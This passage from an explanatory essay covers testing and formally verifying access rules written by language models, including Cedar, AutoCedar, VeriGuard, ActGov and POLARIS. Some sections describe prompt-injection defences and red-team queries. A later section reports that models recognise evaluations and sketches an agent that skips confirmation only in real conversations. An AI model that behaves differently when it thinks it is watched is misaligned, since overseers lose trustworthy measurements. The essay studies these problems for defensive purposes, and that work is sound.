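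Change-impact analysis can't find a fault that both versions of a rule share. A newly generated rule has no earlier version to compare against, but a second model's attempt at the same rule can be used instead.

*Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) presents ACtest, which produces a similar list by running the real system before and after a change, using requests from access logs and other generated tests. It can miss changes that affect only untested requests, but it also tests the software around the rule. If a changed setting made the booking system supply ages in days, the rule's text would not change, so Margrave would report no difference. ACtest could find the problem if its tests included one of the 575 affected requests.

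## What formal verification proves about a rule

A solver that compares two versions of a rule can also compare a rule with a specification. If it shows that the two agree on every request, the result is a machine-checked proof that the rule meets the specification, which is called a formal verification.

### A proof for the cancellation rule

Suppose the airline's specification lists the cancellations to refuse. These are the ones the customer hasn't confirmed, and the ones where the booking is more than 24 hours old, the airline hasn't cancelled the flight and the customer isn't insured. A programmer wrote the rule the other way round, as a list of grounds for allowing a cancellation, and typed 48 for 24. This short program asks Z3, a widely used SMT solver, for a request on which the two disagree:

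```python
from z3 import *
c, a, i = Bools("confirmed airline_cancelled insured")
age = Int("age_hours")

rule = And(c, Or(age <= 48, a, i))
spec = Not(Or(Not(c), And(age > 24, Not(a), Not(i))))

solve(age >= 0, age <= 8760, rule != spec)
```

The solver might return a confirmed request for a 30-hour-old booking that has no insurance and that the airline has not cancelled. The rule allows this request but the specification denies it, so it is a counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by hand, without trusting the solver.

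In outline, the solver treats each of the five conditions (the three facts and the two comparisons of age) as a true-or-false unknown, instead of working through the requests one at a time. This gives 32 combinations, eight of which are impossible because an age can't be at most 24 and also above 48. The rule and the specification differ in only one of the rest, where the customer has confirmed, neither of the other grounds holds, and the age is above 24 but at most 48. The part of the solver that handles arithmetic then finds an age in that range.

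After the programmer changes 48 to 24, Z3 finds nothing and reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, which means that no values make it true. The reasoning is short enough to follow by hand:

1. Suppose the rule allows a request that the specification denies. The customer must have confirmed, so the specification can have denied it only because the booking is over 24 hours old and neither of the other grounds holds. But then the rule would have denied it too.
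2. Suppose the rule denies a request that the specification allows. The specification allows it only if the customer has confirmed and at least one ground holds. But then the rule would have allowed it.

The rule and the specification therefore agree on all 70,088 requests. Only four conditions remain after the correction, and their 16 combinations are the same 16 groups that needed one test each in the earlier proof. That proof assumed the rule compared the age with a single threshold. The solver doesn't need this assumption because the formula contains the whole rule, including any special cases.

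The number of possible requests also affects formal verification much less than exhaustive testing. Adding a refund amount in cents makes exhaustive testing take many hours, but it adds only one variable and perhaps one comparison to the solver's problem.

A counterexample doesn't show how large a fault is. If a model repaired the rule by adding an exception for bookings exactly 30 hours old, the solver would return another counterexample, perhaps at 31 hours, and the model could need 24 rounds to patch every affected age. But the solver would reject every partial repair, whereas a test suite with a single test at 30 hours would accept the first one.

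### Equivalence and inclusion

Two rules are equivalent if they allow exactly the same requests. Rule *A* is included in rule *B*, written *A* ⊆ *B*, if *B* allows every request that *A* allows. The inclusion holds if the solver finds no request that *A* allows and *B* denies. The earlier comparison between two versions of a rule checks inclusion in both directions, and so tests whether they are equivalent.

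Checking the two directions separately shows what kind of mistake a rule contains. The rule with the typo allows 26,332 requests, which are the 26,308 that it should allow plus 24 others. The specification is therefore included in the rule, but not the reverse, so the rule is too permissive and never too strict.

Inclusion is also useful when nobody has written a full specification. "Never allow an unconfirmed cancellation" means that every request the rule allows is among the 35,044 confirmed requests. A solver can prove this for both the correct rule and the rule with the typo. "Formally verified" may therefore mean that a rule matches a complete specification or only that it passes one such check.

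### Why Cedar questions always have an answer

A solver can also time out or return "unknown", and neither outcome proves anything. Cedar's designers restricted the language to avoid this for questions about equivalence and inclusion.

Group membership was the hard part. In Cedar, users can belong to teams and teams to larger teams, but two teams can't contain each other. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a condition that is true only if team A is in team B and team B is in team A. No real set of teams satisfies it, but a solver that isn't given the ban on circular membership will report a false counterexample in which the two teams contain each other.

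A general statement that no team is a member of itself through any chain of teams would fix this, but statements about all teams make the problem undecidable, and the solver may then time out. Any one policy refers to a limited number of users and teams, so Cutler and colleagues' translator lists the ones that could affect the result and states the ban on self-membership separately for each. The example needs these statements only for A and B.

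Cutler and colleagues prove that this translation is sound and complete for checking equivalence, so the solver neither misses a difference between two policies nor reports a false one. Translating and solving a question took 75 milliseconds on average on policies for three example applications. Zelkova, AWS's analyser for checking permissions in its cloud, also uses an SMT solver.

### AutoCedar: building the specification first

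An airline that has only a page of prose has nothing for the solver to compare a rule with. AutoCedar, the system that Vatsa and colleagues built, constructs the missing specification before any model writes the policy:

1. A model proposes the vocabulary the policy will need, such as the types of user and the facts about each object.
2. The model works out how the sentences fit together. A sentence may open a new way to get permission, add a condition to an existing way, or restrict every way at once.
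3. The model writes a small fragment of Cedar for each condition. A solver rejects fragments that allow everything or nothing. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, then sees a plain-English version beside the original sentence and approves or rejects it.
4. An ordinary program combines the approved fragments into floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow. A ceiling is a limit on what the policy may allow.
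5. A model writes a policy, and the solver checks that every floor is included in the policy and that the policy is included in every ceiling. After a failure, the model gets a counterexample and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy. It has 20 attempts by default and can't change the floors or ceilings.

The cancellation rule would have three floors, one for each ground, all requiring confirmation. Together they contain 26,308 requests. If the airline's document clearly rules out other cancellations, the ceiling contains the same 26,308 requests, and only the correct rule passes. If the list of grounds may be incomplete, the ceiling is the set of all confirmed requests, and the policy may allow or deny the other 8,736. The rule with the typo would pass this looser check. AutoCedar therefore prompts the reviewer whenever a document is unclear about whether its list is complete.

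For the 200 cases with reference policies mentioned earlier, Vatsa and colleagues gave the same model, GPT-6-Luna, the same requirements and the correct vocabulary, with and without AutoCedar:

| Method | Finished | Equivalent to the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One direct attempt | 200 | 132 |
| AutoCedar | 197 | 178 |

The 19 finished policies that differed from the reference all had faulty targets. In 16 of them, a floor required the policy to allow requests that the reference denied. In two, a ceiling ruled out requests that the reference allowed, and one target had both problems. Misreading the "or" in the cancellation policy would cause the most common of these faults. If the model attached the confirmation requirement only to the 24-hour ground, the other two floors would include unconfirmed requests. The solver would then reject the correct rule and give the model an unconfirmed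 request as a counterexample, with the instruction to loosen the rule.

A mistake in the vocabulary can be even harder to notice. In one of the paper's examples, members of a band are allowed to download its new album. If the vocabulary records only that a user has the role "band member", members of any other band can download it too. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check can detect this, because all the later checks use the same vocabulary.

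Writing a policy for a fixed target was the easy part. On 221 tasks that came with a target, two models met every target, averaging fewer than three attempts and less than five cents per task. Vatsa and colleagues also note that when AutoCedar builds the target itself, joining the approved floors would produce a policy that passes. The improvement from 132 to 178 must therefore come mainly from interpreting the requirements carefully.

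Another test used policies written from three sets of real requirements, for course registration, conference management and health records. Out of 316 requests, AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. With direct generation, the vocabulary could express 253, and the policies decided 109 correctly.

The 200 cases were probably easier than an airline's policy would be. A program compiled each reference policy from a structured description, and a language model turned the same description into prose, so the prose was unusually explicit. Vatsa and colleagues also haven't evaluated the system with human reviewers. In a separate study, 14 participants preferred AutoCedar's policies in 82 of 98 answers, but they compared excerpts from finished policies rather than looking for mistakes in proposed fragments.

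### VeriGuard, interwhen and ActGov

Other systems also have a language model write rules and a program prove properties of those rules. The systems differ in which properties they prove and who checks the specification.

VeriGuard, from Google, generates rules in Python. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a model write both the function that allows or blocks an action and a set of formal constraints on it. The system then asks the user to settle any ambiguities, runs generated tests, and passes the code to a program verifier called Nagini. Nagini tries to prove a statement of the form

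{*precondition*} *function* {*postcondition*}

which means that if the precondition holds when the function starts, the postcondition holds when it finishes. For the cancellation rule, a model might write the postcondition "if the function returns true, the customer has confirmed". The rule with the typo satisfies it.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, VeriGuard reduced the average attack success rate on a security benchmark from 51.9% to zero. The agent completed 63.3% of its tasks, compared with 42.1% when attacked without a defense. But the proof may have contributed little to this. When Miculicich and colleagues added the components one at a time, attacks stopped succeeding before they added the proof step. A simpler defense, in which a model judged each action directly, also stopped every attack, although the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks.

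On a second benchmark, which tests whether rules stop particular users from doing certain things on websites, VeriGuard's decisions were correct 95.1% to 97.2% of the time. The remaining errors could come from the constraints or from the model that extracts facts for the function at run time. Miculicich and colleagues say that the guarantee depends on the user checking that the constraints match what they want. When no user is available, the system chooses the interpretation that seems most plausible, so no person has checked the specification.

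interwhen, whose developers include researchers at Microsoft, checks an agent's actions while it works and gives it feedback when it breaks a rule. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, describe a version in which a model writes three things in Lean: a specification of the policy, code that checks for violations, and a proof that the code matches the specification. A person then needs to read only the specification.

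They tested the system on 114 telecom tasks from *τ²-Bench*, with a small open model, Qwen3-30B, as the agent:

| Checks on the agent | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 32.17% |
| Python checks from the written policy | 42.11% |
| The same, plus rules learned from recorded runs | 71.10% |
| The same, plus checks for the particular task | 87.70% |
| The full set in Lean, with proofs | 83.77% |

People had validated the full Python set by hand, so the last two rows suggest that generated proofs can replace most of that work with slightly lower performance. The largest gain came from adding rules that the written policy had left out or stated wrongly. For example, the policy told agents to add "at most" 2 GB of data, but the tasks required exactly 2 GB. Even with a valid proof that it matched the original policy, the code would still have let the agent add 1 GB.

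ActGov defends agents against instructions that attackers plant in emails and web pages. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, describe each proposed action with a fixed list of facts, such as whether the tool is on the task's approved list. Each fact can take only a few values. A model proposes rules over these facts, and Z3 looks for a combination of facts and a decision that follow the rules but violate a security requirement:

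∃ *r*, *v*: *possible*(*r*) ∧ *rules*(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬*requirement*(*r*, *v*)

*r* is the combination of facts and *v* is the decision. If Z3 finds a violation, the model revises the rules. Once no violations remain, administrators review the rules before they take effect.

On the AgentDyn benchmark, this reduced the success rate of attacks from 3.6–11.1%, depending on the agent's model, to at most 0.7%. The completion rate for ordinary tasks stayed the same for one of the four models and fell for the others, with the largest drop from 76.7% to 60.0%. Zhang and colleagues then applied rules developed on one benchmark to the tasks of another. No attacks succeeded, but the completion rate for AgentDyn tasks fell to 10%. The security requirements limited only what the rules could allow, so rules that blocked nearly everything still satisfied them.

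The four systems divide the work as follows:

| System | What the proof covers | Who checks the specification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoCedar | The policy lies between the floors and ceilings | A person or a model approves each fragment |
| VeriGuard | The function satisfies its constraints | The user, or nobody in autonomous mode |
| interwhen | The checking code matches a Lean specification | A person |
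| ActGov | The rules never violate fixed security requirements | The requirements are fixed in advance, and administrators review only the rules |

None of these studies measured how often a person would notice an error in the specification.

### Objections to relying on a proof

In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a proof can establish facts about an abstract model of a program but not about a physical machine running it. For governance rules, errors are more likely to come from the facts a system supplies to the rule than from the hardware. If the booking system sends the age in days, the airline gets 575 wrong decisions, even though the proof that the rule matches its specification is still valid.

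This gap is wider when a language model supplies the facts. ActGov relies on a model to decide, for example, whether part of a request came from an untrusted source, and its proof assumes the answer is correct. Bhat and colleagues measured how often such facts were wrong in their system. They found no errors in 14,587 tool calls, which an ordinary program read directly, and none in 398 values that a small model extracted from users' messages. By the rule of three, the small model's error rate is below about 0.75%, if the sample is representative and nobody is trying to mislead the model.

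Defenders of formal verification can reply that the model can include more of the system. Someone could specify that the code calculating the booking's age must return hours, then prove that it does. This would catch the error in units, but not a wrong booking time in the database.

A second objection is that the specification may be wrong. The usual reply is that people can check a specification more reliably than the code because it is shorter. A specification for a sorting program can be two lines long, while the program may have hundreds. This reply is weaker for governance rules. The airline's specification is about as long as the rule, and anyone who can check the specification can check the rule directly.

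For a short rule, much of the proof's value depends on whether someone wrote the specification independently. As with generated tests, one model may misread the "or" in both the rule and the specification, and the proof will then be valid even though the airline makes 26,283 wrong decisions. If a second author reads the "or" correctly, the solver will find the disagreement, whereas a test suite may miss it.

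The reply is stronger for long policies. A person may struggle to predict how 88 rules combine but can easily read a statement such as "no agent may write to a patient's record without confirmation", and a solver can check that statement against all 88 rules together.

A third objection comes from experience with verified systems. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the unverified code that connected the systems to the network and storage. Cedar's developers had proofs about a model of the language but still found nearly two dozen bugs by using random tests to compare the model with the working code.

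Fonseca's team found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, which suggests that the proofs worked within their scope. It would make sense for an airline with a verified rule to spend its testing budget on the surrounding software, checking that the age arrives in hours, that "confirmed" comes from the customer, and that every cancellation goes through the rule.

### Cheap proofs

The work required used to be a strong argument against formal verification. This mattered less for Cedar policies because the solver needs no human help, but proofs about ordinary software could take years. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of code. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a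 verified compiler, were eight times as long as the compiler.

Proof-writing suits language models because mistakes are easy to catch. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, since a small program, the proof checker, rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies this approach to AI agents, which back their commitments with Lean proofs. Any model may supply a proof, but only correct proofs pass. Tests lack this protection because a wrong expected decision looks the same as a right one.

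In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem showed how much less work formal verification had come to require. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing open-source software, and the proofs ran to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Because the proofs concern compiled code, they don't depend on the compiler translating the source correctly.

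OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the system turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. This worked because a fuzz test has the same expected result for every input, which is that the program doesn't crash. Replacing "these inputs" with "all inputs" turns the test into a specification.

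Few tests of a governance rule can be converted this way. A test whose expected result is "deny" for a confirmed request at 30 hours, with no other ground, doesn't determine the decision at 20 hours or at 40. Properties, by contrast, already apply to every request, so a solver could prove that the cancellation rule satisfies all four metamorphic relations described earlier. But the rule with the typo satisfies them too, so someone would still have to give the solver the 24-hour limit.

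Vatsa and colleagues similarly observe that an automated tool can detect a memory error when the program crashes, even if no one has stated what the program is for. But one user reading another's record is an error only if the policy forbids it, and that policy may not appear in the code. Proofs that take little effort to produce therefore help an airline most with the software around its rule, where people can easily agree on requirements such as "never crash" or "always return the age in hours".

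Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe the same shift from the viewpoint of a company that sells verification. An Anthropic engineer had reported that Claude Opus 5.5, given a couple of short prompts, wrote formal models of a software toolkit and produced 16 sets of changes fixing bugs. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct, because the model also chose what to prove. In their view, the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, assumptions and what to leave out of the formal model.

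There is some evidence that people don't keep up with checking whether formal statements match what they are meant to express. *EconCSLib* (2026) is a collection of research papers in economics and computing that AI agents have translated into Lean. By July 2026 it held 24 papers and 986,391 lines, all of which the Lean checker had accepted. People can use the project's dashboard to confirm that each formal statement matches the one in the original paper and adds no assumptions, but they had used it only sparsely. The project describes this human check as the expensive part that remains to be done.

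## Testing rules that a language model interprets

Some rules stay in ordinary language and never become code. One example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Others are the usage policies that companies give to a classifier, here a language model that reads each message and decides whether to allow it. The airline could also paste its cancellation policy into the agent's prompt and let the model decide.

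The earlier proofs compared a rule with an exact specification, which a prose policy doesn't provide. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that parts of the Model Spec list considerations to balance because no single mechanical rule would settle the gray areas. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* similarly distinguishes clear rules from judgment applied in context. Translating such a text into logic can also change its meaning. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that formal languages tend to lose the differences between "may", "should" and "must".

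The inputs are open-ended as well. The cancellation rule has only 70,088 possible requests because other software has already reduced each conversation to four facts. A model that reads the conversation itself could receive about 10^143 different messages of 100 characters, even if customers use only the 26 letters and the space. The 16-test proof also fails, because it assumes that the rule treats all requests in a group alike. A model might accept "yes, cancel it" as confirmation but not "fine, go ahead", or make an exception for a customer with a sad story.

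A model can also give different answers to the same request. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) studies how a policy's wording affects a model's verdicts, which required first measuring how often the verdict changed when the wording didn't. For a rule that a model interprets, *rule(x)* is a probability of allowing *x*, and one passing test shows only that the model can get *x* right.

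The airline could reduce the problem by checking age and insurance in code, as IBM's ToolGuards do, and asking the model only whether the customer confirmed. But confirmation is the hard part to check. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a flight-booking agent with 20 policies and wrote exact checks for 16. The other four, including explicit confirmation, needed a model's judgment.

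### Is the rule unclear, or did the model break it?

Suppose a customer writes "ok, I suppose so" and the agent cancels the booking, but the tester expected a denial. The failed test doesn't show whether the policy is unclear about what counts as confirmation or the model misapplied a clear policy. Someone should rewrite the policy if it is unclear, but rewriting won't necessarily help if the model got it wrong.

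Asking other people to read the policy can show whether the model made a mistake or the policy is unclear. OpenAI wants its rules to be clear enough that one reader can write an answer to a realistic prompt and another can readily tell whether it follows them. If several readers independently agree that the booking should have stayed, the model broke a clear rule, but if they disagree, the policy needs revising.

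The agent's written reasoning also offers some evidence of whether it overlooked a rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examined 6,743 cases in which agents recommended a vendor without a required certification. In 96.0% of them, the agent mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning, so it had rarely just overlooked the rule.

A test may also fail because the tester made a mistake. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI checks its tests of the Model Spec. Each test has a short note explaining what compliance means. People label sample answers as compliant or not, and a model grades the same answers using the note. When the model's grade differs from the human label, a reviewer decides whether the error is in the note, the model's reading of it or the label.

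### From policy text to test queries

POLARIS, which Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *Inverting the Shield*, generates tests directly from written policies. They used 16 policies from nine AI companies and the prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents. The system works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into single prohibitions and turns each into a logical statement. "Do not compromise the privacy of others" becomes, roughly, ∀*x*, *y*, *p*: *User*(*x*) ∧ *Person*(*y*) ∧ *Privacy*(*p*, *y*) → *Forbidden*(*Compromise*(*x*, *p*)).
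2. The people, objects and actions in these statements become a graph. The system merges near-synonyms, and a model adds plausible links, such as one from privacy to medical records.
3. A program takes random walks through the graph, and each walk gives the outline of a violation.
4. A model turns the outline into a query. In the paper's example, someone wants a neighbor's medical records and asks how to get past the hospital's encryption.

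A batch of 28,660 queries cost about $71 and took under five hours.

Clause coverage is the share of prohibitions for which a test suite contains at least one violating query. POLARIS scored 100% on all 13 policy sources in the comparison. Among existing test sets, AirBench covered at least 87.5% of each source, while MaliciousInstruct covered 46% of OpenAI's policy.

POLARIS also exposed more failures on most models. On Mistral-7B, one grader counted 13,722 failures for POLARIS and 2,850 for AirBench, the next best. On Llama-2, a test set of scientific hazards called SOS-Bench exposed more, with 1,034 to POLARIS's 832. Lu and colleagues deliberately compared failure counts rather than rates, as people do in fuzzing, and equalised the number of queries only for the automated competitor. A set of a few hundred queries can't produce thousands of failures, so the totals don't show that a POLARIS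 query is more likely to expose one. On Qwen3-8B, a newer model, the result depended on the grader. One counted 4,389 failures for POLARIS and 1,621 for AirBench, while another counted 520 for POLARIS and 1,390 for AirBench.

### What clause coverage shows

Full clause coverage means that every prohibition was tested at least once, which is useful to know for a long policy. But a generator that starts from the clauses will reach 100% almost automatically, and one query per clause is enough. If the airline's policy bans cancelling without confirmation, a single message demanding an immediate cancellation with no questions asked covers that clause, but it doesn't test an ambiguous confirmation such as "ok, I suppose so". Even three passing requests per clause, drawn at random, are compatible with a failure rate of 63%.

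The link between a query and its clause can also be wrong. One clause forbids extracting content from Mistral's products by unauthorised methods, but the query that Lu and colleagues present for it is about how to make counterfeit currency. Refusing that query is no evidence that a model follows the clause. They found that 92.9% of queries matched the policy at all, compared with 88.9% when a model wrote queries directly from the prose, so the logic helped only modestly. POLARIS also tests only what a model should refuse, so a model that refused every message would pass.

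The percentage depends on how the text is divided. OpenAI's suite has 596 prompts for 225 clauses. Xie and colleagues counted 405 separate principles in the August 2026 version of the Model Spec, and OpenAI had marked 279 of them. Guo and Wolfe describe their suite as a low-resolution view based on simple, everyday situations. Compliance on it ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such cases arise.

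POLARIS sends single messages, so it cannot expose violations that appear only after several turns of conversation. Mishra and colleagues trained a small model to pose as a customer and steer the booking agent towards violations. As scored by exact checks, this model exposed violations of 55% of the 20 policies, while a fixed suite exposed violations of 5% (one policy).

### Scenarios that set principles against each other

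A model can also fail because no answer would satisfy every rule. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such cases. They drew 150,000 pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "business optimization" and "task adherence", and had models write requests that forced a choice between the values in each pair. After adding versions in which the user clearly favored one value, they had over 410,000 scenarios.

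Twelve models answered the scenarios, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favored each value. The researchers used the standard deviation of the scores to measure disagreement. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 produced disagreement among most of the models. The researchers then took 1,000 scenarios from each of three groups and checked five OpenAI models' answers against the Model Spec. An answer failed if at least two of three graders called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

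| Scenarios | At least one of the five fails | All five fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

All five OpenAI models broke the rules in 0.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues read some of these cases and found real conflicts, such as one between assuming that users mean well and withholding risky information.

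Disagreement is still weak evidence about any single scenario. Even in the group with the most disagreement, at least one model usually passed. Models from different companies follow different documents, and Xie and colleagues add that differences in training or ability can make models disagree about a clear rule. Models can also agree about a defective rule, so ranking scenarios by disagreement can put one that exposes a defect near the bottom. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec allows arguments from any point on the opinion spectrum.

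Xie and colleagues instead had a model search the text itself for conflicts. For each one, the model had to describe a concrete situation in which two rules of equal authority apply, argue that no answer satisfies both, and show that nothing nearby in the document resolves the conflict. It reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five. When the same model searched without having to provide this evidence, it reported 221, of which three were real.

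In one confirmed conflict, a developer wants to process a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" automatically and asks for only the translation. One rule calls for giving the translation without comment, and another calls for pointing out false premises. A test written from either rule would fail a model that followed the other. The number of conflicts the search missed is unknown.

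### Models as graders

People can't read thousands of answers, so a model usually grades them. OpenAI's grader scores each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median is at least 6. Using the median smooths out random variation between scores, but it doesn't correct the result if the grader consistently misinterprets the rule.

How well graders match people depends on the task. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the grader agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. But each judgment concerned one named violation. When the three graders in the study by Zhang and colleagues were given the whole Model Spec, any two of them agreed only 68% to 77% of the time. One flagged 48.1% of the answers and the other two about 36%. The graders in the POLARIS experiments differed even more. For the same answers from Llama-2,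 one counted 148 failures and another 1,678.

Graders often err towards leniency. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four graders with clinicians. GPT-5.5 accepted 16 answers that the clinicians considered inappropriate and rejected only one that they accepted. The other three graders were also too lenient more often than too strict. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which concerns human rights, three of the four graders missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while the fourth did the opposite.

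Rewording a policy can also change a model's verdicts, even when the meaning stays the same. Weng and colleagues had models grade against a safety policy and against rewritten versions that human annotators confirmed had the same meaning. Rewriting flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of those that changed on a simple rerun. Moving exceptions to the front caused the most flips in three of the four small models tested. GPT-5.6-sol, a larger model, flipped no more verdicts after rewriting than on a rerun. A classifier that enforces a policy does the same job as these graders, so an airline that tidied up the wording of its policy could change some decisions without meaning to.

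Even a fairly accurate grader can swamp a low failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, and the grader misses a share *m* of violations and wrongly flags a share *f* of good answers, the measured rate is

*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose the agent breaks the policy in 1% of conversations, and the grader misses 30% of violations (*m*) and wrongly flags 5% of compliant conversations (*f*). The measured violation rate is then 5.65%, and about seven in eight flagged conversations are false alarms. To estimate *m* and *f*, someone has to read a sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations.

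### Success in every attempt

Because answers vary, testers repeat each test. The original *τ-bench* introduced a measure called pass^*k*, the chance that a model succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If *c* of *n* recorded attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With 8 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate for *k* = 4 is 70/210, or one third. The tester then averages over all tasks.

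Counting a request as passed only if all eight attempts are correct can distinguish agents with the same average accuracy. Suppose one agent decides every request correctly 90% of the time, and another is always right on 90% of requests and always wrong on the rest. Both average 90%, but over eight attempts the first scores 0.9^8, or 43%, and the second still scores 90%. A tester can find and describe the second agent's faults because it always fails on the same requests, whereas the first may fail on any request.

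An agent that gets each of the cancellation rule's 16 tests right 99% of the time has a 20% chance of passing the whole suite ten times in a row. But all ten runs use the same wording, so they don't show how the agent responds when a customer phrases the request differently. Consistent results also don't show that the agent reads the rule correctly, because it could misread the "or" the same way every time.

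### When models recognise tests

All of this assumes that a model treats a test like a real request. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations and which came from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

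The study measured whether models can recognize a test when asked, not whether they behave differently as a result. The evidence on behavior is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a finding by Aranguri and Bloom that models which mention being tested often behave more safely. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and co-workers that such statements have little effect in reasoning models. The same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. Recognizing a test could bias results in either direction, since a model may also behave worse if it concludes that a simulated action has no consequences.

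Suppose the airline's agent skips confirmation in 5% of the conversations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it identifies 80% of tests, the measured failure rate is 1%, a fifth of the real one. If it identifies every test, testing will never reveal the problem. The 3/*n* bound fails here even if the tester copies the mix of real requests exactly, because the agent's behavior also depends on whether it classifies the conversation as a test. Code like `may_cancel` doesn't have this problem, since it receives the same four facts from a tester as from a customer.

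Generated tests may be especially easy for the agent to recognise. One POLARIS query asks about transferring a key from one "MistralAIAccount" to another, wording that a real user would be unlikely to type. Replaying logged conversations removes such clues. The airline could also grade a random sample of the agent's real conversations, where there is no test to recognise, but any wrong cancellation would already have happened.

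## What deployed systems show

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have published accounts of how they check rules and the software around them. They combine tests, code analysis and proof, but nearly all the evidence comes from the companies that built the tools. These companies can count the faults they found, but they don't know how many they missed.

### Automated Reasoning checks

Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Amazon's Bedrock service, compare a chatbot's answers with a company's policy. Language models translate the question and answer into logic, and a solver checks the result against formal rules that represent the policy. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* describes one kind of test for the rules and another for the whole process, including the translation.

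The tool tests the rules by generating scenarios from them, each a set of facts and a decision that can occur together under the rules. A person then judges whether the scenario should be possible. In AWS's example, full-time employees with at least 12 months' tenure are eligible for parental leave, but the tool produces a scenario in which a full-time employee with 3 months' tenure is eligible. The reviewer rejects the scenario and explains why in plain language, and the tool proposes a change to the rules. This fault can arise if a rule makes some employees eligible without excluding everyone else.

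A person must approve these scenarios, unlike tests that copy their expected decisions from code. If the tool generated scenarios from the mistyped cancellation rule, one might show a confirmed customer cancelling at 40 hours with no other ground for doing so. A reviewer who knew the 24-hour limit could reject that scenario.

AWS states in its documentation that testing "validates that your policy's rules are correct". A rejected scenario reveals a fault, but an approved one shows only that one situation is acceptable. If a reviewer saw 50 scenarios chosen at random from all those possible for the cancellation rule with the typo, they would have a 1.7% chance of seeing a wrong one. AWS shows the scenarios most likely to be wrong first, which should improve the odds, but it gives no figures for how well this works or how often reviewers notice a mistake. The scenarios also can't include facts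 that the rules leave out.

The tool saves approved scenarios as tests, each of which checks that its scenario is still possible. These tests catch only later changes that make an approved scenario impossible. Deleting a rule never does that, so the tests would still pass if someone deleted every rule.

Question-and-answer tests can catch that mistake, because a tester can write a wrong answer and expect the result "invalid". They also test the translation. For example, suppose an employee who has worked full-time for two years asks whether they can take parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. The tester expects "valid", but if the models record the tenure as 2 months instead of 24, the test can fail even though the rules are right.

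A "valid" result means that the translated claims follow from the rules and the stated facts. Suppose the chatbot answers that the employee is eligible and will receive full pay, but the formal rules have no variable for pay. The models can translate only the claim about eligibility, so the solver can prove that claim but doesn't check the one about pay. For this reason, AWS advises testers to check the list of untranslated claims. The solver also assumes that what the employee said about the two years is true.

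Several models translate each text, and the tool reports the translation as ambiguous if too few of them agree. This exposes some unclear wording but misses any misreading that all the models share.

### How Amazon built Cedar

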